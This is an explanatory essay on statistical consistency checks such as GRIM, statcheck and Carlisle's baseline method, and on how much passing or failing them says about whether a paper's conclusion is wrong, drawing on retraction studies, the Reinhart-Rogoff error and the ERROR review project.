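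If the most consistent trials were also the most accurate, the treatment does not work. But five trials is a small number, and Nowbar and colleagues knew each trial's result while they were looking for contradictions. They also did not adjust for the number of reports per trial, which ranged from one to 13, although contradictions have more places to appear in a trial with more reports. They suggested that less careful centers might have accidentally contaminated the cells with something that made the treatment work better.

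The number of errors seems to matter. A paper with many contradictions deserves suspicion, but the evidence that a single wrong p-value predicts anything is weak. Brown and Heathers' data requests don't settle whether visible errors predict hidden ones. Some of the articles they could examine had severe hidden errors, but they had requested data only for the articles that looked worst. They note that the psychologist Leroy Wolins, who described a similar set of requests in 1962, received data from nine authors and found gross errors in three cases. Wolins's cases had not been chosen for visible errors. Nine data sets are too few to establish a rate, but hidden errors may be common in papers that look fine.

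### What a pass is worth

A paper can pass a check even if it is wrong. An incorrect number may happen to be mathematically possible. In an example from van der Zee and colleagues, a group of 58 people has a true mean of 4.28. GRIM detects the error if the author types 4.27, but not if the author types 4.26. The numbers may also accurately summarize bad data. Nowbar and colleagues point out that if someone invents scores for individual patients and then calculates the mean and SD correctly, both will be mathematically possible.

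Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much a pass should reassure a reader. Suppose 30% of the conclusions in some field are wrong, and a check has a sensitivity of 10%, meaning that 10% of the papers with wrong conclusions fail it. Its false alarm rate is 2%, meaning that 2% of the papers with right conclusions fail it too.

Out of 1,000 papers, 300 have wrong conclusions, and 30 of these fail the check. Of the 700 with right conclusions, 14 fail. So 30 of the 44 papers that fail, or 68%, have wrong conclusions. Of the 956 papers that pass, 270, or 28%, have wrong conclusions. A failure therefore raises the probability that a conclusion is wrong from 30% to 68%, while a pass lowers it only to 28%.

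In symbols, the rule for a pass is

P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) / P(pass)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(pass | wrong) is one minus the sensitivity, or 0.90. P(pass) adds up the two ways to pass:

P(wrong | pass) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.270 / 0.956 = 0.28

The asymmetry is easier to see with odds, meaning the probability that the conclusion is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. The odds start at 3 to 7. A failure multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, 0.10/0.02 = 5. A pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92, which hardly changes them, because almost all papers pass this check whether their conclusions are right or wrong.

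If its assumptions hold, a hard check gives no false alarms about whether all the printed numbers are correct. But this calculation is about whether the paper's conclusion is correct, and a paper with a correct conclusion can still contain a typing error. Even GRIM can therefore give false alarms in this sense, and the rate might be well above 2%. Of the 71 articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 15 (21%) failed only because of inconsistencies that hardly affected the conclusions.

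The table shows how the results depend on the two rates if 30% of conclusions are wrong. The last row uses Cole and colleagues' rule of three or more contradictions, with retraction as a proxy for a wrong conclusion.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Probability of a wrong conclusion after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 28% | 68% |
| 60% | 2% | 15% | 93% |
| 95% | 2% | 2% | 95% |
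| 60% | 20% | 18% | 56% |
| 70% | 34% | 16% | 47% |

The value of a pass depends mostly on the check's sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 10% to 60% lowers the probability of a wrong conclusion after a pass from 28% to 15%. The value of a failure depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At a sensitivity of 60%, raising that rate from 2% to 20% lowers the probability of a wrong conclusion after a failure from 93% to 56%. The sensitivity of real checks has to be measured, and it differs between honest errors and fabricated data.

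The starting probability matters too. If only 1% of trial reports had problems serious enough for retraction, a report with three or more contradictions would have only a 2% chance of being one of them. This is one reason Cole and colleagues recommend responding to contradictions by requesting the data rather than dismissing the trial.

Passing several checks is more reassuring than passing one only if the checks catch different errors. Suppose a paper passes ten checks, each with a sensitivity of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If the checks fail independently of one another, the probability that the paper's conclusion is wrong drops to about 15%, about the same as after passing one check with a sensitivity of 60%. If all ten catch the same errors, the last nine passes provide no further evidence.

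A check that cannot run should not count as a pass. Statcheck found no errors in any of the pizza papers, but it could not read most of their test statistics, partly because it does not search tables. It also found no p-values in 81 of Claesen and colleagues' 394 papers. For such papers, the probability of a wrong conclusion stays at 30%. Human readers also miss contradictions. In Cole and colleagues' study, 299 of the 479 contradictions were noticed by only one of the three scientists, so many reports would have looked cleaner with a single reader.

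### Does agreement indicate truth?

Philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether a set of statements fitting together well is a reason to believe them. They call this fit coherence, and they usually mean that the statements are consistent and also support one another, so that each is more likely to be true if the others are.

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that agreement can be evidence of truth. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement makes the story highly probable, even though none of them deserves much trust alone. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all made the same mistake.

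A simple calculation supports Lewis. Suppose there are ten suspects, one of whom is guilty. Each of two witnesses names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The chance that both name the culprit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that both name one particular innocent suspect is (0.5/9)², or about 0.003. There are nine innocent suspects, so the chance that the witnesses agree on a wrong name is about 0.028. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

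0.25 / (0.25 + 0.028) = 0.9

If two witnesses each pick the right suspect out of ten only half the time, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. With 100 suspects, they would be right 99% of the time, because they would be less likely to pick the same wrong name by chance.

Now suppose the second witness always repeats what the first one said. They agree whether or not the first is right, so their agreement leaves the probability at 0.5. If the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently, agreement raises the probability only to 0.59.

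In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), the philosopher Laurence BonJour went further than Lewis, arguing that agreement among independent witnesses could make their story probable even if no single report had any credibility of its own. The same example shows the problem with this claim. If both witnesses pick one of the ten suspects at random, each is right 10% of the time. They both name the culprit with probability 0.01 and agree on an innocent person with probability 0.09, so when they agree, they are still right only 10% of the time. The philosopher Erik Olsson pressed this objection in *Against Coherence* (2005), and BonJour eventually gave up the coherence theory. Lewis's version avoids the problem because he required each report to have some credibility of its own.

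A more coherent story is not always more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and at least somewhat reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no general measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more probable, even if both were equally probable before anyone testified. This is because which story is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Olsson proved a similar result.

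For example, suppose that two stories each have three parts, and that a different witness confirms each part. Before anyone testifies, each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Story A has a 15% chance of being wrong in exactly one part and a 75% chance of being wrong in all three. Story B has a 90% chance of being wrong in exactly two parts. If witnesses are one-tenth as likely to confirm a false part as a true one, three confirmations raise the probability that story A is entirely true to 86%, and that story B is to 92%. If they are six-tenths as likely, the figures are 28% for A and 24% for B. Which story is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so no single ranking of the two by coherence identifies the more probable story in both cases.

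Adding a detail can make a story more coherent but less probable. In a 1994 article, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield described a detective who has strong evidence that a man committed a crime, and a credible witness who reported seeing him 200 miles away at the time. If the detective adds that the witness saw the man's identical twin, everything fits together. But the longer story can't be more probable than the shorter one, because it includes everything in the shorter one plus a claim that might be false.

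The main problem with checking a published paper is that its statistics aren't independent of one another. The author's software calculates the mean, the SD, the t statistic and the p-value from the same file. If the file contains the wrong patients, readings from a faulty instrument or invented answers, all four numbers will be affected but will still agree. Their agreement is evidence that the author copied the results correctly, but it adds little evidence that the data are accurate. Repeated answers from one AI model raise a similar problem.

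A contradiction, by contrast, shows an error even when the sources are not independent. If two witnesses name different culprits and there is only one, at least one witness is wrong, whether or not they have talked to each other. The same holds for a mean and a sample size that cannot both be right. This is another reason a failed check can be strong evidence when a passed check is not.

A second study by another team, with its own participants and instruments, comes much closer to independent evidence. But readers cannot always tell how many separate studies they have. Van der Zee and colleagues noted that none of the four pizza papers mentioned sharing a data set with the others. If the four papers had agreed perfectly, a reader might have counted them as four separate pieces of evidence, even though they all came from one group of diners at one restaurant.

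## What share of consequential honest errors can the checks reach?

The value of passing a consistency check depends on what share of consequential errors the check would catch, meaning errors that change a main conclusion or a decision based on it. Nobody has measured this share directly, but a rough estimate is possible for honest mistakes, based on what researchers know about when mistakes enter a study and how they affect the published numbers. The estimate excludes deliberate fabrication, which works differently.

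### When an error leaves a mark

An error breaks a relation among published numbers only if it affects some of those numbers and not others. A mistake in the data file usually affects all of them, so they still agree.

In an invented trial of a painkiller, 20 patients get the drug and 20 get a placebo, and each patient rates their pain from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. The drug group's ratings add up to 87, so the mean is 4.35. The table gives examples of what could go wrong from the start of the trial to the end.

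| Stage | Error | Does it break a relation among the published numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Patients choose their own treatment, and those with milder pain choose the drug | No |
| Measurement | One group rates its pain in the morning and the other at night | No |
| Data entry | A nurse types 2 instead of 7, so the total falls to 82 | No: the mean becomes 4.10, which is possible for 20 people |
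| Processing | An analyst swaps the labels of the two groups | No |
| Processing | An analyst drops a patient who answered 4, but the paper still gives the group size as 20 | Yes: the mean becomes 83/19 = 4.37, which is impossible for 20 people |
| Analysis | Each patient answers on seven days, and the analyst treats the 280 answers as if they came from 280 people | Only if the paper prints the degrees of freedom, which would be 278 instead of 38 |
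| Reporting | An author types 4.53 instead of 4.35 | Yes: 4.53 is impossible for 20 people |
| Interpretation | The authors conclude that the drug also prevents pain | No |

The two errors that are certain to fail GRIM are fairly harmless. Swapping the groups is much worse, because it makes a useful drug look harmful, but every mean, SD and p-value would still be possible.

An early error can break a relation if it pushes the data outside known limits. Suppose the nurse had typed 77 instead of 7. The mean would rise to 7.85, which looks unremarkable, but the SD would rise above 16. On a scale from 0 to 10, the SD of 20 ratings cannot exceed about 5.1, the value when half the patients answer 0 and half answer 10. A reader who knows the scale can therefore tell that something is wrong. Most data-entry software would reject a rating of 77, so an error this obvious is less likely to reach publication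 than a 2 in place of a 7.

### Contaminated cells and hidden causes

Some of the most damaging errors happen before there are any numbers. Biologists often experiment on cell lines, which are populations of cells that descend from a single sample and keep dividing in the laboratory. Sometimes cells from another line get into the dish and take over. A team might then report that a drug slows the growth of breast cancer cells by 40% when the cells actually came from a cervical tumor. The growth rates, SDs and p-values are all correct. Only the name of the cells is wrong, and no arithmetic connects the name to the numbers. To find the error, someone has to test the cells' DNA and compare it with a reference profile, which serves as an anchor.

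An unmeasured common cause is just as hard to detect. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 people who don't drink coffee. Coffee has no effect on lung cancer, but 500 of the coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 100 of the others. If 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, the coffee drinkers will have 55 cases and the others 19. Their paper can correctly report that coffee drinkers had almost three times the risk, with a tiny p-value. If the researchers never asked about smoking, the paper contains no number that conflicts with the conclusion that coffee causes cancer.

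Readers can still criticize such a study, and experts often do. But thinking of an alternative explanation takes knowledge of the subject, and it rarely proves the conclusion wrong.

### Could the published tables have exposed Reinhart and Rogoff's error?

A few consequential errors do leave detectable traces. In 2010, the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that linked high government debt to slow economic growth. It became influential in Europe, where it helped the case for austerity. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts how, three years later, PhD student Thomas Herndon tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment. He found that a key spreadsheet calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it should have included.

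The published paper contained enough information to expose this mistake. One table lists each country's average growth from 1790 to 2009 at different levels of debt, with an overall average at the bottom. Fourteen countries have a figure for the highest level, where debt is at least 90% of national income. Those 14 figures average 2.0% a year, but the table gives the average as 1.7%. Rounding each figure to one decimal changes it by at most 0.05 percentage points, so rounding cannot explain the gap. Leaving out the first five countries in the alphabetical list, Australia to Denmark, does give 1.7%.

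The paper's most quoted figure, an average growth rate of −0.1% for the most indebted countries after the Second World War, was harder to check because the paper did not print the country averages behind it. Herndon and two colleagues recalculated the figure as 2.2%. The spreadsheet mistake accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and from the weight that Reinhart and Rogoff had given to each country, neither of which made the published tables inconsistent. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted to errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

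A consistency check could therefore have shown that something was wrong with the averages, but not how much of the result depended on other choices. Finding that out required the spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff provided.

### What retraction notices say

Retraction notices, which journals publish when they withdraw a paper, give some idea of how often serious errors arise at each stage. Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024), in *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, reviewed 884 notices from medical and related research. They excluded retractions that involved gross misconduct.

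Of these notices, 367 (42%) described problems with generating or acquiring data, such as faulty measurements, misidentified cells or patients missing from a group. Another 248 (28%) described problems with preparing or analyzing data. Both figures include 31 notices that described both kinds of problem. The remaining 300 either gave other reasons, such as a flawed study design, or were too vague to classify, like one that cited only "wrong content with serious consequences".

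Checks on published numbers are unlikely to catch problems in generating data, and they can't catch many of the analysis problems either. In three of the notices that Baldridge and colleagues quote, someone had switched two groups of participants or two sets of answers, like the swapped labels in the painkiller trial. In another, the analysis did not sufficiently limit the influence of extreme values. Calculations with these errors still give internally consistent results.

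The boundary between the two categories is also blurry. Baldridge and colleagues counted wrongly entered data as a problem with acquiring data, but someone else might call it a processing error. Two reviewers read each notice and initially disagreed about the reason for 281 of the 884.

An earlier study by Arturo Casadevall, Grant Steen and Ferric Fang examined 423 retractions in which no one had identified misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014) summarizes the results. The most common causes were laboratory errors, analytical errors and irreproducible results. Contamination caused 27% of the retractions before 2000 and 11.5% of those after, while the share caused by analytical errors rose from 12.2% to 23.1%. Casadevall and colleagues suggested that better laboratory techniques might explain the first trend and larger data sets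 the second. If they are right, a larger share of errors now arises during analysis, where a consistency check has at least some chance of catching them.

Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed researchers whose papers were listed in a database as retracted because of data management errors. Ninety-seven agreed that such errors were at least partly to blame. Of the 85 who gave a usable description of the main error, 16 had processed or analyzed data incorrectly, 12 had made a data coding error, nine had entered data incorrectly, and nine had lost data, materials or documentation. The others named 14 more types of error. The most common cause was inattention, followed by technical problems and miscommunication.

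### Why retractions are a biased sample

A paper gets retracted only if someone notices an error, shows that it is serious and persuades the authors or the journal to act. Some kinds of error are much more likely than others to lead to retraction.

Casadevall and colleagues found few retractions for contaminated cell lines, for example, even though biologists knew the problem had affected numerous publications. Journals may also leave a refuted paper in place. One well-known paper reported a bacterium that could use arsenic instead of phosphorus. Other scientists soon showed this was wrong, but the paper was still unretracted when Casadevall and colleagues wrote about it in 2014.

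Errors of design and interpretation are probably the most underrepresented among retractions. A critic who suspects a hidden common cause, for example, can seldom prove it, and the authors can reasonably disagree. Minor reporting errors are also rarely retracted, because journals usually just correct them.

Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, told Retraction Watch that retractions for error are less biased than those for misconduct because authors initiate them. But he added that so few scientists retract their own work that the statistics may reflect which fields and countries have started doing so more than they reflect errors in general.

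Authors' answers also have a selection problem. Fewer than 5% of the delivered emails from Kovacs and colleagues led anyone to start the survey. More respondents denied that data management errors had caused their retraction (120) than agreed (97).

Some retractions that look like honest errors may also involve misconduct that the notice does not mention. In an earlier study, Casadevall and others checked notices against additional sources and attributed only 21% of retractions to error. Scientific American reported that previous estimates had been 1.5 to 3 times higher. Reviews of narrower groups of papers give similarly low figures, 14.9% in *Retractions in Rheumatology* and 21.5% in *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*.

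### What reviewers find when they have the data

It would be better to examine papers that nobody already suspects. In 2024, Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan started a program to do this. ERROR, short for "Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research", pays reviewers to check influential psychology papers and their data and code. According to Nature, a reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, up to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds at most minor errors.

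The program aimed to review 100 papers in four years, but it had completed only four reviews by July 2025, according to *The ERROR project*, Elson's post on Gelman's blog. ERROR has published reports on at least six papers. One report, on a 2019 paper about genetically modified food, mentions a few issues that were probably typing errors. The table describes the other five.

| Paper | Severity | Main errors | Could a reader have found them in the paper alone? |
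|---|---|---|---|
| Hehman and colleagues (2018) | Major | Outcome variable did not properly adjust for population | Not with a consistency check |
| Lades and colleagues (2020) | Moderate | Missing corrections for running many tests; repeated answers treated as independent; duplicate participant IDs | Possibly the missing corrections |
| Cikara and colleagues (2014) | Minor | Rounding, effect sizes, a typing error in the degrees of freedom | Probably some of them |
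| Joel and colleagues (2017) | Minor | 38 predictors reported instead of 40; 1.30% instead of 1.34%; unexplained handling of missing data | Possibly the number of predictors |
| Wessel (2018) | Minor | Values copied incorrectly from other papers, missed papers, a coding mistake in a figure | No, but the copied values could be compared with the original papers |

The paper by Lades and colleagues, on emotions during the Covid-19 pandemic, is a borderline case. It stated that the authors had corrected their results for running many tests, a step that makes it harder for any single result to count as significant, but they had done so only in the supplementary materials. ERROR found that 11 of the article's 42 significant results lost significance after correction, though the main conclusions survived. If the article printed a test statistic with each p-value, a reader could have recalculated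 the p-values and seen that they were uncorrected. But nobody could have found the duplicate IDs without the data.

Only one of the six reports, published in January 2025 (ERROR, 2025), describes an error that affected a core conclusion. It concerns a study by Hehman and colleagues of whether police in the United States kill disproportionately many Black people in regions where White residents show more racial bias. They measured bias with implicit association tests, which infer people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. They concluded that implicit prejudice and stereotypes predicted the killings even after accounting for the region's demographics.

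The problem was the outcome variable, a difference between two proportions. In an invented example, Black residents of every region are twice as likely as other residents to be killed by police. If Black people are 2% of a region's population, they will make up 3.9% of those killed, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. If they are 20% of the population, they will make up 33.3% of those killed, a difference of 13.3 points. The relative risk is the same in both regions, but the difference is seven times as large in the second. If White residents' test scores happen to vary with the Black share of the population, the scores will appear to predict the killings.

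The ERROR reviewer used a model that took better account of population and found no significant relationship between prejudice scores and killings. A separate measure, of how strongly people associate Black faces with weapons, still predicted the killings. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction.

This resembles the coffee example, except that the researchers had data on the hidden factor. A statistician might have spotted the flaw from the description of the method. But the printed results correctly summarized an unsuitable model, so recalculating them would not have revealed the flaw.

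Six papers are too few to say how common major errors are, and they are not a random sample. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, and by August 2024 they had agreed for just 17 of 134 selected papers. Some authors had lost their data or could not legally share them. Authors who expect a reviewer to find something embarrassing may also be more likely to refuse.

Reviewers were also hard to find, because they need considerable technical skill and no conflict of interest with the authors. Many who qualify are PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, who may risk their careers by criticizing more senior colleagues. To reach 100 papers, ERROR would have needed to publish about one review every two weeks. Hussey began teaching a course on error detection in 2023, partly to increase the supply of reviewers.

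Even a review with full access to the data can miss errors. In the first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the papers that Jan Wessel had summarized in a literature review. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. According to Nature, Wessel's own simulation gave a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

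### A rough estimate

The share of consequential honest errors that the checks can reach is the product of three numbers:

reach = a × b × c

Here a is the share of consequential honest errors that arise after the data exist, b is the share of those that break a relation a check could test, and c is coverage, the share of papers that report enough to run the check. The estimate ignores earlier errors because they seldom break such a relation.

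Retraction studies have measured a. Of the 584 notices that Baldridge and colleagues could classify, 248 (42%) involved preparing or analyzing data. If all 300 unclassified notices did too, the share would be 62%. Casadevall and colleagues reported the lowest figure, attributing 23% to analytical errors after 2000. Since retractions underrepresent errors of design and interpretation, the true value is probably toward the lower end.

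Researchers have also measured coverage, but only in psychology. GRIM could test 71 of the 260 articles Brown and Heathers examined, or 27%. Statcheck found p-values in 313 of the 394 papers Claesen and colleagues examined, or 79%. Fields that use large samples or report results differently will often have lower coverage.

Nobody has measured b, so any value is a guess. It is more than zero, because the Reinhart and Rogoff table contained an average that did not match its own rows, and one of the articles that failed GRIM had a serious spreadsheet error. But switched groups and unsuitable models usually create no inconsistency, and neither did the major error in Hehman and colleagues' paper. A range of 5% to 30% seems reasonable.

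| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: arises after the data exist | 23% | 40% | 62% | Measured in retractions |
| b: breaks a testable relation | 5% | 15% | 30% | Assumed |
| c: coverage | 27% | 50% | 79% | Measured in psychology |
| Reach | 0.3% | 3% | 15% | |

In the middle estimate, these checks can reach about 3% of consequential honest errors. The low and high estimates are less plausible because each requires all three numbers to be at the same end of their ranges. The calculation assumes that papers with serious errors report as much detail as other papers. If they report less, the checks reach a smaller share.

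At a sensitivity of 3%, a pass provides almost no evidence about whether the conclusion is right. In the earlier example, with a false alarm rate of 2%, a pass would lower the probability of a wrong conclusion only from 30% to 29.8%.

The estimate counts only consequential errors that themselves fail the check. A paper might also fail because of a typing error, which could lead someone to request the data and find a more serious problem. This is roughly what happened with the pizza papers. How many more consequential errors the checks reach this way depends on whether visible errors predict hidden ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

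ERROR's reports could eventually replace the guess for b with a measurement. Someone would need to run the consistency checks on the published version of every paper in which a reviewer found a consequential error, then count how many of those errors the checks catch. Twenty such errors would give only a rough estimate. If the checks caught three, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%.

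### Is it worth running checks that catch so little?

One view is that the checks mostly find trivial errors. Most of the inconsistencies that Claesen and colleagues confirmed did not change whether a result was significant, and many of the articles that failed GRIM had only one or two minor errors. In the papers that ERROR reviewed, the errors easiest for a reader to find were rounding and typing errors, which affected no core conclusion. Authors have to spend time responding to these findings, and a public list of errors can damage someone's reputation even if none of the errors matters. Journals may also treat a pass as proof of quality and examine design and data less carefully.

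The opposing view is that a check that finds few consequential errors can still be worthwhile if it takes little effort to run. Statcheck can process thousands of papers without human help, so most of the work is reviewing the results it flags. Claesen and colleagues had to review 377 flagged results to find the 44 that changed significance, or about nine for each useful finding. If each review takes five minutes, each useful finding takes about 45 minutes.

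ERROR's full reviews are far more expensive. Its budget of 250,000 francs for 100 papers is 2,500 francs per paper, or 15,000 francs per major error if one paper in six has one. The comparison is not quite fair, because a change in significance is often less serious than a major error, and full reviews find problems that no consistency check could. But the checks can cover many papers whose authors would never agree to a full review.

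Finding a serious error can also bring large benefits, especially in medicine, where a flawed result can spread widely before anyone checks it. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative called Audit Clinical Evidence, whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. The flawed trials had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles. The auditors look for misconduct as well as honest error, so these figures do not measure what arithmetic alone would have found.

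The objection that many inconsistencies are trivial is a good reason not to judge a paper by how many it has, but a weak reason not to look for them. It is strongest when people have to check papers by hand, or when they publish every flag without first asking whether it matters. A bigger concern is that a paper can pass the checks and still reach an unsound conclusion, and running fewer checks would not fix that. Catching other kinds of error requires other methods, such as reviews of the data or language models that read the whole paper. The best such model caught 99% of the errors in a benchmark in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026).

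A quick check can help people decide which data to request. Averaging the 14 growth rates in Reinhart and Rogoff's table takes about a minute. The result would have given readers a reason to ask for the spreadsheet in 2010, three years before Herndon found the mistake, though it would not have refuted the paper.

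## How well do the checks detect fabricated data?

A typing error usually leaves one number that disagrees with the others. Someone who invents results can make all the numbers agree, and then the arithmetic checks find nothing. But the invented numbers can still be very unlikely to arise by chance, so most tests for fabrication are soft checks, which compare the reported figures with what real data usually look like.

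### Groups that are too alike or too different

The best-known soft check applies to randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or control group. Papers on these trials usually include a table of baseline variables, which are the patients' ages, weights and other characteristics before treatment. If the assignment was random, any difference between the groups in these variables is due to chance, and statisticians know how large chance differences tend to be.

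In *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017), Brown, a co-inventor of GRIM, gives the example of two groups of 100 people with mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74 and SDs of 8.71 and 8.52. A t-test gives an unremarkable p-value of .64. Under honest randomization every p-value is equally likely, so about 10% of such comparisons should give a p-value above .90, another 10% between .80 and .90, and so on. People who make up two similar averages are also making up a p-value, probably without realizing it. If nine of a trial's ten baseline variables have p-values above .70, the groups look too alike.

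The British anesthetist John Carlisle developed a method that combines these p-values into one:

1. Calculate a p-value for each baseline variable from the means, SDs and group sizes.
2. Convert each p-value into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A p-value of .50 becomes 0, and .95 becomes 1.64.
3. Add up the z-scores and divide by the square root of their number, k: Z = (z₁ + … + zₖ) / √k
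4. Convert Z back into a single p-value for the whole trial.

For example, Brown combines p-values of .95, .84, .43, .75 and .92. Their z-scores add up to 4.54, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03. Chance would make the groups at least this similar about 2% of the time. That is weak grounds for suspicion, because about 100 out of 5,000 honest trials would look at least as odd.

Carlisle first used the approach in 2012, on trials by the anesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) reports that the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. For *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle screened 5,087 trials published in eight medical journals between 2000 and 2015. Chance alone should put 10% of trials within .05 of either end of the p-value scale, where the groups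 are suspiciously alike or suspiciously different. The actual figure was 15.2% among the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

The 43% figure overstates how well the method works, because some journals had retracted trials after this same kind of analysis. At a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, Carlisle flagged 90 trials. These included only eight of the 72 retracted trials, a sensitivity of 11% if we treat retraction as fabrication. Fujii had written seven of those eight.

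Journals later retracted at least 10 of the 90 flagged papers and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. The most prominent was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some of its participants had not been individually randomized, so the method had detected a real flaw but not a fabrication.

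### What else can make a trial look suspicious?

The main objection to Carlisle's method is that it treats baseline variables as independent. Taller people tend to be heavier, so if chance puts more tall people in one group, that group will probably also be heavier. The method counts this as two coincidences when there was only one.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Dividing by √k gives Z a variance of 1 only if the z-scores are independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is

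1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five variables and a correlation of .5, the variance is 3. Results that should occur in 10% of honest trials then occur in about 34%.

Brown found this problem in a trial of a hepatitis drug for children, which ranked as the seventh most suspicious paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial had three baseline variables: two scores for liver damage and their sum. Leaving out the sum changed the combined p-value from .00002 to .001, and the other two scores were probably related to each other as well.

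Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, studied a related test that other researchers had used on a suspect group's trials. They simulated 31 honestly randomized trials with 17 baseline variables each and repeated this 100,000 times. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so about 15% of the time when the correlations among the variables were .4, and about 36% of the time when they varied between .4 and .9. The lead researcher of the real trials had admitted fraud, so the accusation was correct, but the test was weaker evidence for it than it had seemed.

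Papers rarely report the correlations between variables, so a reader has to guess them. In *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, Proschan and Shaw (2020) show how much the result of a check can depend on that guess. They examined a study by Fujii of 24 dogs in three groups with nearly identical baseline figures. Mean heart rates were 141, 143 and 140, and three of the eight variables had the same mean in every group. They compared two of the groups by adding up the squares of the eight z-scores. Honest randomization gives an average total of 8, whatever the correlations, but the dogs' total was 0.26. The probability of a total this low would be about .00001 if the variables were independent and .14 if they were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of .9 between every pair, which Proschan and Shaw considered unrealistically high, it would be .0055. They concluded that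 the figures justified an investigation but that a baseline table alone can hardly ever prove fraud.

Reporting mistakes can also trigger the check. A common one is to confuse the SD with the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group size. In a psoriasis trial that Brown examined, the authors had apparently labeled SDs as standard errors. If the label had been right, patients' ages would have had an SD of about 80 years. With the label corrected, the trial's combined p-value rose from .006 to about .79. In another flagged trial, an average IQ of 92.0 was probably a typing error, since 103.0 would have produced the printed p-value.

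The method also needs variables that can take many values. With yes-or-no variables such as sex, only certain p-values are possible, so they can't be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) shows that applying the method to such variables gives p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude.

Klang and Olsson tested how many extreme results such explanations could account for. They applied the method to 568 trials indexed by the medical database PubMed over 18 days in February 2022, and 26.2% had extreme results, compared with an expected 10%. Allowing for possible mix-ups between SDs and standard errors reduced this to 20.6%. Assuming a correlation of .4 between all the variables in a trial reduced the original figure to 17.1%, and assuming .8 reduced it to 9.2%. Klang and Olsson thought correlations as high as .8 throughout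 were unlikely, so some of the excess probably reflects real problems.

Those problems need not come from fabrication. The groups were too different in 18.3% of the trials and too alike in only 7.9%. Brown points out that someone inventing baseline data usually wants to show that the randomization worked, and so has little reason to invent large differences. Mistakes and poor randomization seem more likely explanations for most of the excess.

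### What individual participant data reveal

By 2017, Carlisle was an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia* and had begun analyzing every randomized trial submitted to it. For some trials he also obtained individual participant data, the row-by-row records behind the summary figures. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials from February 2017 to March 2020. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he considered it fatally flawed.

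| | With individual data (153 trials) | Without (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Contained false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper reported five baseline variables, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle looked for repeated values, copied blocks of rows and impossible entries, and recalculated the published results. One trial, which the journal had already published, had a spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, and he could see the copied segments only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In another, he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

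A few problems were visible without a spreadsheet. One paper reported 32 rates, each with an even number of patients as its numerator. Another reported 23 p-values, 21 of which were wrong.

The study also gives an estimate of how well the baseline check works. A rule that flagged combined p-values below .01 would have caught only 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%), and would also have flagged 13 of the other 453 trials (3%). The 16% may be too high. In the first two years, Carlisle often requested a trial's spreadsheet because its p-value was low, which made him more likely to find false data in those trials.

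#### How much of the difference is due to selection?

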